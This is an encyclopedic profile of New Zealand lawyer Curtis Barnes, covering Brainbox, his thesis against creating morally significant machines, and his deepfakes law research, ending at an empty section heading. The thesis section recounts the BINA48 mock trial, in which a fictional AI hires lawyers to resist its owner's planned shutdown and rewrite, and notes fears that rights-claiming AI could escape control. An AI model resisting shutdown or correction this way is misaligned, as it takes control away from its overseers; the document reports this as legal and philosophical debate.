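# Curtis Barnes: New Zealand lawyer and co-founder of the Brainbox Institute

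## Barnes's education, career and role at Brainbox

Curtis Barnes is a New Zealand lawyer and researcher who has written on the law and ethics of new technology. In 2018, he and Tom Barraclough, a fellow University of Otago law graduate, founded Brainbox, a consultancy and think tank also called the Brainbox Institute.

In 2017, writing alone, Barnes argued for a policy to prevent the creation of morally significant machines, meaning machines that people could harm or wrong because the machines' own interests count morally. He wanted to act well before the technology arrived. In 2019 he and Barraclough wrote about deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made with machine learning that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Although deepfakes were already in circulation, the two men advised New Zealand to try its existing statutes before passing substantial new ones.

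The 2017 work is the only one Barnes wrote alone. Barraclough co-wrote each of Barnes's main publications since then and usually spoke for them in public, so it is often impossible to tell which of the two an idea came from.

### Law study and legal practice

The earliest dated document from Barnes's career is his 2017 Master of Laws thesis at Otago, *Law and Ethics of Morally Significant Machines*. Its subject headings include robot rights, personhood, embodied cognition and machine learning, an unusual range for a law thesis. According to his undated contributor profile at Lawfare, an American legal publication, he received the degree with distinction. Neither the university's entry for the thesis nor the Lawfare profile lists an earlier degree.

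Barnes's work as a lawyer is undocumented beyond two remarks. The NZ Herald, covering the deepfakes report in 2019, called Barnes and Barraclough "lawyers turned researchers". This suggests that Barnes practised before 2018, or at least qualified to, but the newspaper named no firm and gave no date of admission to the bar. Colin Gavaghan, an Otago law professor, also counted him among a generation of young lawyers in his foreword to the report.

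Barraclough's early career is much better recorded than Barnes's, and readers can easily mistake it for a shared one. Barraclough graduated from Otago in 2013 with a degree in politics and first-class honours in law. From 2011, while still a student, until about 2018, he worked with Warren Forster, a specialist in New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which pays for injuries regardless of fault. Barnes was not part of this work, which included running test cases, filing official information requests and writing reports on why injured people struggled to get their disputes heard.

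### The founding of Brainbox

In 2017 Barraclough was collecting material on a predictive system used by the Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body that runs New Zealand's injury scheme, while Barnes was writing about whether a machine with a body could have moral standing. Their conversations during Barnes's master's study drew Barraclough further into artificial intelligence, and they founded Brainbox in 2018.

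The published accounts of why they set it up come from Barraclough, so they explain his motives better than Barnes's. He had learned from his years in the injury system that large institutions deal more readily with an outsider when they know that person's goals and place in the policy landscape. A named organisation with a reputation in technology policy would make those relationships easier to form. It would also administer research grants and serve as their public face.

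Brainbox has done both consultancy for clients and grant-funded public-interest research from the start. A May 2019 press release on Scoop, *Resist rushing to new "deepfake" law, study finds*, describes it as "a research company and think-tank" concerned with law, policy and emerging technologies. Barnes's documented work there is almost entirely research. The known consultancy clients, including the New Zealand government and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, appear in descriptions of Barraclough's career.

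### Funding and legal form

Most of the money for the research that bears Barnes's name came from the New Zealand Law Foundation, which funded the deepfakes study, Perception Inception, through its Information Law and Policy Project. The foundation's *Current research projects focus on the regulation of fake news and video* (2019) lists a contribution of up to $80,250. The foundation named Barraclough and Barnes as the study's leaders, which is good evidence that Barnes was more than an assistant on it.

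The study took nine months. The acknowledgements in *Perception Inception* (2019) are dated 17 May 2019, so Barnes and Barraclough must have begun around August 2018, in the year Brainbox was founded. They also thanked two smaller supporters: a law and technology centre at Otago named after the Law Foundation, and the AR/VR Garage, an Auckland economic development scheme for virtual and augmented reality.

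The Law Foundation continued to fund their work. It funded a report on court decisions, which it announced in *Justice system must bring legal data into 21st century* (2020). *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*, a release on Scoop, records that it also funded a report on computer-readable legislation the following March. Brainbox's early research relied heavily on this one funder.

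Brainbox began as a limited liability company. Barnes and Barraclough signed the 2019 acknowledgements as directors of Brainbox Limited, which is the strongest evidence that Barnes was a director. The company structure needed little administration, suited a consultancy and did not stop Brainbox from winning public-interest grants, but it was less suited to philanthropic funding. In 2024 Barraclough said he intended to move Brainbox to a not-for-profit model, partly to reach philanthropic funders and partly to formalise its public-interest purpose. He planned to set up a foundation in 2025.

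Whether he did so is unconfirmed. Brainbox was still active under the name Brainbox Institute in October 2026, but it also used that name while it was a company, so the name is not evidence either way.

### Collaborators

Gavaghan had the closest institutional tie to the early work. In 2019 he was an associate professor of law at Otago and held the New Zealand Law Foundation Chair in Emerging Technologies. His foreword to *Perception Inception* called Barnes and Barraclough "two of New Zealand's brightest young legal minds". He was a senior academic in their field, but he also had ties to the study. He had been director of the University of Otago's Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies, which gave the study extra support, and the university lists the study among the centre's projects.

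Hamish Fraser brought the technical knowledge for the project on legislation as code, which means writing legal rules in a form that computers can process. *Hamish Fraser*, a page on the government website Digital.govt.nz, describes him as an adviser, developer and former elected councillor who was working on the idea inside the public service. Barraclough said on a podcast, Memia's *Tom Barraclough*, that they met after he saw Fraser post on Twitter about the data structure of a statute Barraclough knew well. In 2023 Barraclough and Fraser founded a separate company, Syncopate, which turns regulatory documents into structured data. Barnes does not appear among its founders.

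Forster, who had worked with Barraclough on accident compensation, joined Barnes on two later reports, one about court judgments and one about accessibility law. The Law Foundation called Forster an independent researcher in 2020, so he worked with Brainbox from outside the organisation.

### Main publications

- 2017: *Law and Ethics of Morally Significant Machines*, by Barnes alone, is his master's thesis on machines that people could wrong.
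- May 2019: *Perception Inception*, by Barnes and Barraclough, covers deepfakes and other synthetic media under New Zealand law.
- December 2020: *Judgments as Data*, by Barraclough, Barnes and Forster with the open legal data project OpenLaw NZ, is about publishing court and tribunal decisions as structured data.
- March 2021: *Legislation as Code*, by Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, runs to 175 pages on the uses and dangers of putting law into computer code.
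- 2021: *Deepfakes and synthetic media*, by Barnes and Barraclough, is a fifteen-page chapter in Routledge's *Emerging Technologies and International Security*.
- No date in the catalogue: *Making New Zealand accessible*, by Forster, Barraclough and Barnes, sets out a design for accessibility legislation. The Australian policy library APO lists it under Barnes's name.

The order of names does not reliably show who did what. The cover of *Perception Inception* lists Barnes first, but the New Zealand legal database that hosts the report lists Barraclough first. The Law Foundation's catalogue, *Publications & Resources*, lists Barraclough, Barnes and Forster as principal investigators of *Judgments as Data*, without describing how they divided the work.

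The press material, by comparison, features Barraclough more than his co-author Barnes. The May 2019 release quotes Barraclough throughout but not Barnes. Barraclough also explained the findings when the Law Foundation announced *Judgments as Data*, so readers who know these projects from news coverage will have heard only from him.

### The editorship at *AI and Ethics*

Lawfare's profile also describes Barnes as an editor of *AI and Ethics*, then a new journal from the academic publisher Springer. Its founders, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty (2020), welcomed its first readers in *Past the tipping point?* on 5 October 2020, after at least five years of preparation. John MacIntyre of the University of Sunderland and Larry Medsker of George Washington University were the editors-in-chief, and Rachel Moriarty was the publishing editor at Springer.

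Barnes's own rank is less clear, and Lawfare gives neither a title nor a term of office. *Exploring the benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from MacIntyre's university, the University of Sunderland, reported that around 100 researchers and practitioners had joined the editorial board. "An editor" could well mean a seat on that board. This would be a real mark of standing for someone three years past a master's thesis, but a much smaller job than running the journal.

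Lawfare's profile of Barnes probably dates from late 2020 or later, since Lawfare is unlikely to have called him an editor of the journal long before it opened. The profile describes him in the present tense as "a director at Brainbox".

### Brainbox and Barnes since 2021

Brainbox worked more on the regulation of online platforms after 2021. In 2022 it became the first project lead of the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency, an international group working on openness in the technology industry. According to Tech Policy Press' page *Tom Barraclough*, Brainbox led the design and development of the coalition's Transparency Initiatives Portal alongside the Global Network Initiative, a body through which technology companies and civil society groups work on free expression and privacy. Tech Policy Press connects only Barraclough with this work.

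A more recent project returned to a worry that Barnes and Barraclough had written about in 2019. Te Rourou, a New Zealand foundation, worked with Brainbox and several youth organisations on a study of 28 young people, most aged 16 to 24. In *Young people say AI is eroding trust online, report finds*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the participants considered internet access essential for school, jobs and banking. They also said that scams and misinformation had already made them wary, and that generative AI had made it even harder to judge whether something online was real. The study is too small to show how common these views are among young New Zealanders. Lagonsin names Ellen Strickland as Brainbox's lead researcher and does not mention Barnes.

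Barnes's position at Brainbox is uncertain throughout this period. The last dated source that places him there is the Law Foundation's December 2020 announcement, which mentions "Tom Barraclough and Curtis Barnes of Brainbox Institute". Three months later, Brainbox published *Legislation as Code* with his name on it. In *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), the foundation lists him as one of three co-authors but doesn't give his employer. Being a co-author doesn't establish that he was on Brainbox's staff, since Fraser was also a co-author and was not.

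Later descriptions of Barraclough as "the Director" of Brainbox are weak evidence that Barnes left, since contributors often supply their own short biographies and have no reason to list their colleagues. Tech Policy Press uses that phrase in a profile that must date from 2022 or after because it mentions the coalition, but Lawfare's *Tom Barraclough* calls him "a director", the same words that Lawfare uses for Barnes. In 2026 Ben Reid, who writes the Memia newsletter, called Barraclough "a founder and director" of the think tank in his written introduction to the podcast and "the founder and director" in his spoken one.

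Barnes may have left Brainbox, or he may have kept a directorship while others did the public work. The evidence fits both, and his present occupation is unconfirmed.

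## The 2017 thesis against creating machines that can be wronged

In *Law and Ethics of Morally Significant Machines: The case for pre-emptive prevention*, Barnes asked what might help or harm an AI system itself, whereas most writing on AI ethics is about how the technology will help or harm people. All the claims attributed to him here come from the thesis's abstract, which gives his conclusions and outlines his reasoning.

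The subject was already decades old in 2017. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than people expected. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig set out a range of possible legal statuses for AI, from property to a fully responsible legal entity. Detailed discussion stayed fairly rare until the years around Barnes's thesis, when it grew quickly.

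### Moral significance, moral personhood and legal personality

Philosophers often call an entity whose own interests count morally a moral patient. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, use a wheelchair to explain the idea. A wheelchair can matter a great deal, but only because of what it does for its user, whereas a dog matters for its own sake.

Barnes treated moral significance as a matter of degree, with moral personhood at the upper end. A machine person would be a machine that people could harm "to a degree similar to ourselves".

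Philosophers disagree about what gives an entity this standing. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, adopts sentientism, the view that only beings with experiences that feel good or bad to them are moral patients. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, draw instead on the political philosopher John Rawls. They argue that a person needs a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is worth living for, and that a machine could have both without feeling anything. A policy of prevention would have to choose between these views or cover both. A policy based only on sentientism would cover a simple robot that felt pain, which would not be a person on the Rawlsian view, but would exclude a sophisticated agent that felt nothing, which could be one.

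Legal personality is a status conferred by law, and an entity can have either legal personality or moral standing without the other. Harris notes American precedents for treating corporations and ships as legal persons since at least the nineteenth century, though nobody thinks a ship has feelings. Enslaved people were moral persons, but the law treated them as property. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, uses the legal terms for two kinds of legal person, "natural" persons, who are human beings, and "juristic" persons, such as companies.

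### How a machine might come to have interests

Barnes thought that designers might build a morally significant machine outright or give a machine the tools to develop moral significance on its own. He traced the possibility to "certain contemporary paradigms in AI".

In machine learning, a system adjusts itself in response to data or experience, so nobody has to write every rule it follows. Embodied cognition is the theory that thinking depends on having a body that acts on its surroundings and feels the effects. Grounded cognition is the closely related theory that a creature understands a concept like "hot" by sensing heat and pulling away from it, not just by linking one symbol to others. A system has intrinsic motivation when its rewards come from within, such as from finding something new or improving its own predictions, rather than from finishing a task someone has set.

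*Artificial Suffering* (2021), by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, sets out four necessary conditions for a machine to suffer. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself. States that are bad for it, such as frustrated preferences, must enter that model. It must also be unable to recognise the model as a model, so that it cannot distance itself from what the model contains. A robot whose model of its own body met these conditions would experience damage as happening to *it*. Metzinger also warns that suffering could become commercially attractive, because a source of intrinsic motivation that a system could not remove might make it learn faster. He does not claim that the four conditions are sufficient, so meeting them would not prove that a machine suffers.

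It is unclear how much a body matters. McClelland notes that joy and anger have an important bodily component in animals, and he leaves open whether a system without a body could have anything equivalent. Much of the current argument is about language models, which mostly have no bodies, so Barnes may have been picturing a different kind of machine.

### The argument for prevention

The thesis's argument has five steps:

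1. Existing approaches to AI could lead to a machine with interests of its own, and perhaps to a machine person.
2. Law and policy would then have to consider the machine's interests as well as those of humans.
3. This would cause serious problems for property, legal personality and rights.
4. It would be very hard to decide which systems matter and which do not.
5. The demands on people would be so great, and the likely harms to humans and machines so serious, that policy should prevent the creation of such machines in advance.

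Expert opinion gives the opening step reasonable support. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected or leaned towards rejecting it. Butlin and Lappas describe a 2023 study that listed fourteen indicators of consciousness drawn from neuroscience. No existing system had more than a few, but engineers could probably build most of them with current techniques. The study assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness requires life, and if he is right, a machine could have all the indicators and still feel nothing. Still, a case for precaution needs only a realistic chance that conscious machines are possible.

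According to Barnes, the law would then have to settle how people may design the machine, what they may use it for, what they may do to it and what they must provide for it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if an AI resembled humans in every morally relevant way, its makers would probably owe it extra duties because they had brought it into existence.

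Lawyers had already argued the conflict between property and rights in a mock trial, first in San Francisco in 2003 and again in Florida in 2005. *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006), adapted from the Florida hearing, describes the invented case. The Exabit Corporation owns BINA48, an intelligent computer that it trained to handle customer calls. Exabit plans to disconnect the computer and change its hardware and software, which would end its personality. BINA48 emails several lawyers for help and offers to pay them from the more than $10,000 it has earned answering questions online.

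Exabit can switch off, rewrite or sell BINA48 if it is only property, but if BINA48 is a moral person, switching it off for good looks like killing. A negative right, which forbids interference, would prevent Exabit from switching BINA48 off. A positive right, which requires someone to provide something, might oblige Exabit to pay for electricity and repairs indefinitely. Exabit would also need BINA48's consent to put it to work, and so would keep very few of an owner's rights.

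Legal personality alone would not solve this. Companies have it, but their shareholders still own them and can wind them up. BINA48 could have the same status, with a bank account and the power to sue, but its owner might still be free to shut it down.

The judge in 2003 refused to stop Exabit because BINA48 had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, but he suspended his order so that BINA48 could appeal. In 2005, one of the two judges would have denied standing until public attitudes changed the law. The other would have protected BINA48 because nobody knew whether it was conscious, while letting Exabit ask for a temporary shutdown if the machine broke the law or deliberately damaged the business.

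A temporary shutdown may be a better compromise than it sounds. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could recognise an AI as a person and still allow its suspension to protect people from catastrophic harm, provided that someone stored its state and reviewed the decision. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Their argument weakens the claim that humans must give up control over machines to grant them rights. The argument would not help Exabit, which faces no catastrophe and wants to change BINA48 permanently.

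Other difficulties would remain even if the courts solved this one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that an artificial person might split into many identical copies that later merge, which makes it unclear what "one person, one vote" would mean. They therefore call for a new political philosophy. Barnes thought a social partnership between human and machine persons was too problematic to justify.

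### Objections to the argument

Barnes argued that prevention would reduce harm to the machines as well as to humans. But a machine that nobody builds cannot benefit. Metzinger himself notes that merely possible persons do not suffer, so a ban could not benefit BINA48.

The better defence concerns the amount of suffering in the world, not the good of any particular machine. Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reason, and conscious machines might one day far outnumber people. This argument works well if the machines' lives would be bad. BINA48, however, tells its lawyers that it loves every day it lives. Ruling out happy machines too requires something like Metzinger's further assumption that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Barnes's abstract contains no such assumption, so this half of his case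 depends on expecting the machines to fare badly. That expectation isn't far-fetched, since a machine person would probably begin life as somebody's product.

His appeal to human interests is more open to objection. Barnes wrote that the partnership would challenge "anthropocentric hegemony", the idea that humans are in charge, but this would be a poor reason to ignore a person who already existed. Schwitzgebel and Garza deny that being non-human, or being made by humans, appreciably reduces what people owe to a being like us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar likewise deny that anyone can disregard a person's standing because it complicates life for others.

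Neither objection defeats a decision, made beforehand, not to create such machines. A couple who decide against having a child because of the cost wrong nobody, though they could not give the same reason for neglecting a child they had. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves leave open whether people ought to create artificial persons. This is the best case for acting early, and it helps to explain why Barnes was much more willing to restrict a technology here than he was with deepfakes two years later. But if burdens on humans count, so do benefits. McClelland accepts that a ban could deprive people of advanced AI if such AI turned out to need states that would feel good or bad to a conscious system, but he thinks critics have to show that it does.

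The hardest problem with a ban is practical, because it requires drawing the line that Barnes called fraught. McClelland considers a rule against building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, and finds that people disagree about where the uncertainty begins, since only some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models.

He proposes to ban AI with "valenced" states instead, meaning states that *would* feel good or bad if the system were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. They don't, whether or not they are conscious, because they lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart. Researchers have begun to look for valenced states in language models, for instance by studying which conversations a model leaves. But a model may only be imitating human reactions from its training data, so the test is far from ready. The ban would also permit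 the unfeeling persons that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe.

Developers could also break a ban by accident. Butlin and Lappas give the example of Perceiver, an AI architecture whose designers unintentionally reproduced parts of a "global workspace", a structure that one leading theory links to consciousness.

### Later proposals and the debate in 2025 and 2026

Among well-known proposals, Metzinger's is the closest to Barnes's. He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, with terms that can be revised as knowledge improves. His reasons are suffering and ignorance, whereas Barnes also relied on the burden on humans and their law. Metzinger had made some of these points in less formal publications since at least 2009, so Barnes was not the first to argue for restraint. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*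 (2024) argues that Metzinger's argument is unsound in its current form because it rests on a category error.

Butlin and Lappas oppose a moratorium because research could teach developers how to build useful systems that are not conscious. They would allow work on possibly conscious systems only if it added significantly to that understanding and had safeguards against suffering. They say an organisation that comes to believe it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause and not deploy it. This approach handles the line-drawing problem better than a simple ban, since any ban needs tests and developing them requires research. Metzinger concedes that research meant to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it. However, the principles are weak because they are voluntary and the companies they are meant to restrain have commercial reasons to continue.

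By late 2026 the question had become a public dispute. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, report that the AI company Anthropic had banned abusive behaviour towards its models, and argue that empirical tests alone can never settle whether an AI is conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, insists that AIs have no feelings and must stay that way. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he worries mainly that people could not control a system that believed it had rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against personhood for current AI and recommend, among other things, non-conscious AI.

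Barnes's conclusion now has organised support. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a wide range of political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026 and which opposes designing AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". They also count a dozen US states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. But such a law would not stop anyone from building a machine like BINA48, which would then have no standing to ask a court for help.

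## Deepfakes and the case for using existing law

In May 2019, Barnes and Barraclough published Perception Inception, a study of how New Zealand law applies to synthetic media. Its best-known advice is to avoid "substantial" new law, but they expected some statutes to need amendment and named one that did.

### Three categories and three conditions

New products appeared almost daily during the research, and Barraclough and Barnes thought any list of them would be out of date as soon as they wrote it. Part 2 of their report therefore sorts technologies by what they do:

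- **Capture** technologies turn light or sound into digital data. A digital camera is the obvious example.
- **Manipulation** technologies change digital data, or create data that looks as if a camera or microphone had recorded something. Photoshop and animation software both belong here.
- **Display** technologies turn data back into light or sound, through a screen or a speaker. This category also includes the image, audio and video files themselves.

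A smartphone does all three. The categories overlap, because a digital camera processes data as it captures it, but the authors did not think this was a serious problem. The framework covers noise-cancelling headphones but not oil paintings, because they involve no digital technology.

Three conditions describe how people encounter the results. "Veridicality" is how much something appears to be a reliable record of a real event. People who see a realistic photograph tend to assume that it came from a camera, and overlook what software did to it. "Multiplicity" means that many people may have worked on one video, often for different purposes and without knowing each other. "Dissemination" separates sharing a video from making it, since a video that is never shared may do less harm.

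The framework also divides harms into those of creation, content and dissemination, because different laws deal with each. Filming someone secretly is a harm of creation, for example, and defamation is a harm of dissemination. The authors advise anyone worried about a technology to first ask which harm they want to prevent.

This definition of synthetic media is deliberately broad, and is meant to show that deepfakes are made of parts that existing law can already handle. Because it includes every digital photograph, it is much too broad to identify anything dangerous. That depends mostly on the conditions and the types of harm.

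### Why the report rejects a line between fake and real

A ban on manipulated video would be too broad, because all digital media involves some manipulation. For example, when Barnes and his co-author spoke to a parliamentary committee by video link, they found that the software had a "touch up my face" function.

Heavy manipulation can even produce a reliable image. Barraclough and Barnes give the example of the first picture of a black hole, which scientists assembled in 2019 from the radio signals of eight telescopes. No camera could have taken it, yet it was accurate enough to support further research. Some cars likewise combine images from several cameras to show a view from above, where there is no camera, and drivers rely on it to avoid hitting things.

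People can also deceive without digital manipulation. The report describes three conmen who obtained more than €8 million by impersonating the French foreign minister, using make-up and a replica of his office.

The paper asks how far manipulation has affected a recording's reliability as a record of real events, which depends on what people are using the recording for. Whether someone has altered a video is a question of fact, but whether the video misleads anyone depends on who showed it to whom and what they claimed about it. According to the paper, the main danger for lawmakers is confusing these two questions.

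This argument is strong against a ban on manipulated media but weaker against a more careful definition. A 2018 bill in the United States Senate, which the report discusses, covered recordings that "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of someone's speech or conduct. The report's own test of veridicality is very similar, since it depends on whether a reasonable person would believe that a camera or microphone had made the recording. So a statute can describe deepfakes fairly precisely, but that doesn't settle whether it should ban them, since a convincing parody could also fit the description.

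### The case against substantial new law

According to the press release on Scoop, at least 16 statutes and formal guidelines touch on the harms of synthetic media. Many of them apply whether or not a video is fake. A person who demands money by threatening to release a humiliating video can commit blackmail even if the video is genuine, and censors can ban material because of what it shows, regardless of how it was made.

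However, a law can apply to a harm without providing a good remedy. Barraclough and Barnes point out obvious gaps but take no position on whether each law is adequate. Their survey shows that existing laws already applied to deepfakes when they appeared, but it cannot show that victims would get help. They expected individual cases to reveal any flaws, which is a reasonable way to develop law but hard on the people involved in those cases.

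Barnes and his co-author also worried about freedom of expression. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects expression in images and sound as well as words, and the government must justify any limit on it. Lying is not generally illegal, so a general ban on false video would be a major change. The word "deepfake" also had no settled meaning. The *New Zealand Listener* had run a special issue called "Deep Fake" that was mostly about online misinformation in general. A ban using such a loose term might cover far more than Parliament intended, or officials might enforce it only against views they disliked.

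Gavaghan, who had ties to the study, supported this caution in his foreword, where he wrote that "not every new risk needs new law".

The remaining argument is that a new statute would face the same practical obstacles as existing law. Legal action is slow and expensive, forensic experts are scarce, and the person who made a video may be anonymous or overseas. The actor Scarlett Johansson had already tried to get fake pornographic videos of herself removed and given up. "Enforcing the existing law will be difficult enough," Barraclough said in the release on Scoop.

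A new offence cannot identify an anonymous uploader, but it can reduce what the police must prove once they find the uploader. The practical argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a new law would solve the problem than against the claim that it would help. Alex Sims, a professor of commercial law at the University of Auckland, later took roughly this position. *Legislative gap leaves New Zealand exposed to deepfakes* (Clement, 2024) reports that Sims thought New Zealand law was far behind, but also that even excellent law would fail without other enforcement measures.

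Much of what Barraclough and Barnes recommended was administrative:

- Agencies should agree on who handles which harms, and tell the public.
- They should check whether they and private organisations can get forensic help.
- They should warn people about deceptive media without making them distrust all recordings.
- Anyone who makes or shares highly realistic synthetic media should consider labelling it.

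The authors also saw an opportunity for New Zealand, with its strong visual effects industry, to sell forensic services abroad.

### Privacy instead of property

Some lawmakers wanted to give people a property right in their own face and voice. The report cites a New York bill that would have made a person's persona property they could sell or leave to their heirs. Film companies including Disney opposed it.

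Barraclough and Barnes recommended that New Zealand instead rely on privacy law, alongside copyright's existing protection. In *Hosking v Runting* (2004), the Court of Appeal had refused to recognise a claim for misappropriating someone's image. Barraclough and Barnes thought existing law protected the interests behind such a claim, and that Parliament should fill any gaps by extending privacy statutes.

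The authors argue that the Privacy Act can cover deepfakes, even though privacy law normally protects true information that someone wants to keep private and a deepfake shows something that never happened. The Act gives people a right to ask for the correction of information about them, which would make no sense if wrong information did not count as personal information. A false video of an identifiable woman can therefore still be information "about" her. This is a good argument that the Act applies, but it is less certain that the Act gives her an effective remedy, which the authors say depends heavily on the facts.

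Privacy law also suits ordinary victims better than a property right, which is most valuable to people who make money from their appearance. Most people just want to stop others from using theirs.

### Elections and international security

The report applies its method in detail to elections. Section 199A of the Electoral Act 1993, as it stood in 2019, made it an offence to publish a statement that the publisher knew was false in an important respect, in order to influence a voter. It applied only on polling day and the two days before. The Act defines a "statement" to include visual images, so Barraclough and Barnes concluded that a malicious deepfake of a candidate would almost certainly count as one.

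A voter who shared the video believing it was real would commit no offence. The authors considered extending the offence to people who were reckless about whether a statement was true, but thought this would be unfair while few people had heard of deepfakes. They expected the standard to become stricter as awareness grew, so by their reasoning the case for extending the offence is stronger now.

They also had doubts about the two-day period, because investigators might need weeks to show that a video was false, and sometimes might never manage it. They suggested that if Parliament extended the period, it should base the length on how long voters take to move on from a story. They judged that existing law worked relatively well in these narrow circumstances but relatively badly outside them, and left the wider problem for further debate.

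The mere existence of deepfakes can make people doubt a video, a danger that no election offence would fix. This happened in Gabon, where the government released a video of President Ali Bongo when he had been abroad for months for medical treatment. His opponents called it a fake, and the dispute was one of several factors that led to an attempted coup. Hany Farid, an American digital forensics expert, was suspicious of the video but could not tell whether it was authentic.

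Barnes and Barraclough wrote about synthetic media again in a 2021 chapter of a Routledge book on international security. A library catalogue lists the chapter's scope as global and files it under "truth", which suggests a wider subject than the New Zealand statutes covered in the 2019 report.

### An intimate deepfake and section 216G

Suppose a man uses a colleague's Instagram photographs to put her face on a performer in a pornographic video from the internet. Under the framework, he has manipulated files but captured nothing, because other people filmed the performers and photographed his colleague. The result looks like a recording of her, so it meets the condition of veridicality. Multiplicity makes it harder to decide who is responsible, because the software's developer and anyone who reposts the video are also involved. Dissemination begins when he shows the video to somebody else.

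Broadly, section 216G of the Crimes Act 1961 defines an intimate visual recording as a photograph, video or digital image made using any device without the subject's knowledge or consent. The subject must be in a place where they would expect privacy, and be undressed, having sex or using the bathroom. Other sections make it an offence to make, publish or, in some circumstances, possess such a recording.

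It is unclear whether this covers the man's video. "Any device" could include a computer, but a recording of a person in a private place seems to mean camera footage, and no camera filmed his colleague there. A camera did film the performer, but she may have agreed to it.

Barraclough and Barnes therefore asked Parliament to clarify whether section 216G is mainly an offence against capture or against manipulation. They took no position themselves and wanted interested groups to have a say first, because the offence carries criminal penalties and broad wording could infringe the Bill of Rights Act.

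The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 covers the man if he posts the video online. Its general offence requires the prosecution to prove that he intended to cause harm and that the post caused serious emotional distress. Intent is difficult to prove if he says he posted it as a joke or never expected his colleague to see it. In 2022 Parliament added section 22A, which makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording of someone without their consent, whether or not the poster intended harm. But if a deepfake is not an intimate visual recording, prosecutors still have to rely on the general offence.

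The law firm Chapman Tripp notes that Parliament turned down an opportunity to name explicit deepfakes in the law. The uncertainty identified in the 2019 report therefore lasted for years, though not because the report had advised Parliament to leave it alone.

### Laura McClure's bill

Laura McClure, an ACT party MP, proposed to settle the question with a member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister. It was drawn from the parliamentary ballot in October 2025 (RNZ, 2025). The *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* would extend the definition of an intimate visual recording, in both the Crimes Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act, to recordings "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The recording need only appear to show the person in an intimate situation. The man's video would clearly qualify, and section 22A would apply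 if he posted it.

McClure told a select committee in July 2026 that police struggled to prosecute explicit deepfakes because they had to prove an intention to cause harm. The Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026) reports that she acknowledged one successful prosecution earlier that year. Existing law therefore had some use, but only a limited one if, as she said, police tend not to pursue such cases.

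Barraclough and Barnes wrote that any necessary new law would probably take the form of "nuanced amendment", and the bill is close to that. McClure called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" in Scoop's *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*. Netsafe (2026), the online safety organisation that handles complaints under the Harmful Digital Communications Act, praised it for building on an established framework instead of creating a separate one for deepfakes. The Helen Clark Foundation (2026), a think tank, wanted only one small change.

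The bill does go further than the report in one respect, because the man would commit an offence by making the video even if he never showed it to anyone. In 2019 Barraclough and Barnes treated making such material without sharing it as a potentially lesser harm, and asked the Privacy Commissioner to begin a public discussion about whether people can reasonably expect others not to make it.

The bill's reasoning is also different. Its explanatory note refers to "self-ownership" and to misappropriating a person's image, which is closer to the property approach that the authors rejected. This makes little practical difference, because the bill creates an offence rather than a right that someone could sell.

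The bill's drafting raises the concern about free expression that the authors had expected. The Law Society's submission, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, notes that the bill does not seem to account for satire or political speech. A crude fake of a politician in his underwear might count as an intimate visual recording, depending on how courts read "appears to show". Dexter's *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support* describes the target more narrowly, as material that purports to show a real person in genuine intimate circumstances. Such wording would better protect obvious satire.

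The bill may also be too narrow. It covers only synthetic images made without the subject's knowledge or consent, so the new wording might not protect a woman who agreed to her partner making one but not to his posting it.

Other proposals depart much further from the 2019 advice. Taylor (2026) reports in *Relief that online harm concerns are being addressed* that a separate parliamentary inquiry into online harm found current laws "not fit for purpose". The inquiry recommended an independent national regulator and, according to Biometric Update's *NZ Parliamentary Committee recommends age assurance for social media*, called for a ban on deepfake pornography. Barraclough had not ruled out a regulator in 2019, but he wanted to know what standards it would apply and whether existing agencies could do the job better. McClure told the select committee that her bill was only a "first step", and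 suggested that MPs also consider a wider overhaul of the law and possible regulation of AI.

Parliament gave the bill a unanimous first reading in May 2026. The progress page for New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) showed it still before the select committee in early August, with the committee's report due on 19 November. The election came before that date, and News Wire's *Modern slavery bill passes select committee with nine sitting days left* (2026) reported on 1 September that the House had nine sitting days left. Unfinished bills lapse when a Parliament ends unless the next one revives them, and as of December 2026 it is unconfirmed whether this one survived.

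## Legislation as code, judgments as data and accessibility law

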